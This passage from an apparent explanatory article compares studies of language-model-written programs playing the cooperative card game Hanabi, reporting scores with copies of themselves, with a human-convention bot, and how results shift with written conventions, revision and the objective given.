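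In Hanabi, separately written programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 19.5 when playing together, while the best specialized agents, separately trained off-belief agents, averaged up to 24.3. But agents that play well with their own kind can still play badly with others. With a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players, one group of off-belief agents scored only 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9. When the researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 a written description of those conventions, its score with the bot rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that two copies of the bot achieve.

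The two papers use different models and mostly different games, so they don't directly contradict each other. Hayler and colleagues' programs were also written in one attempt, and Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision seemed essential for consistent results. Weaker models also did worse in their experiments.

The results also depend on what the models are asked to maximize. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead of compatibility with strangers, more capable models scored higher with exact copies of their programs but lost more when paired with programs from other runs of the same model.
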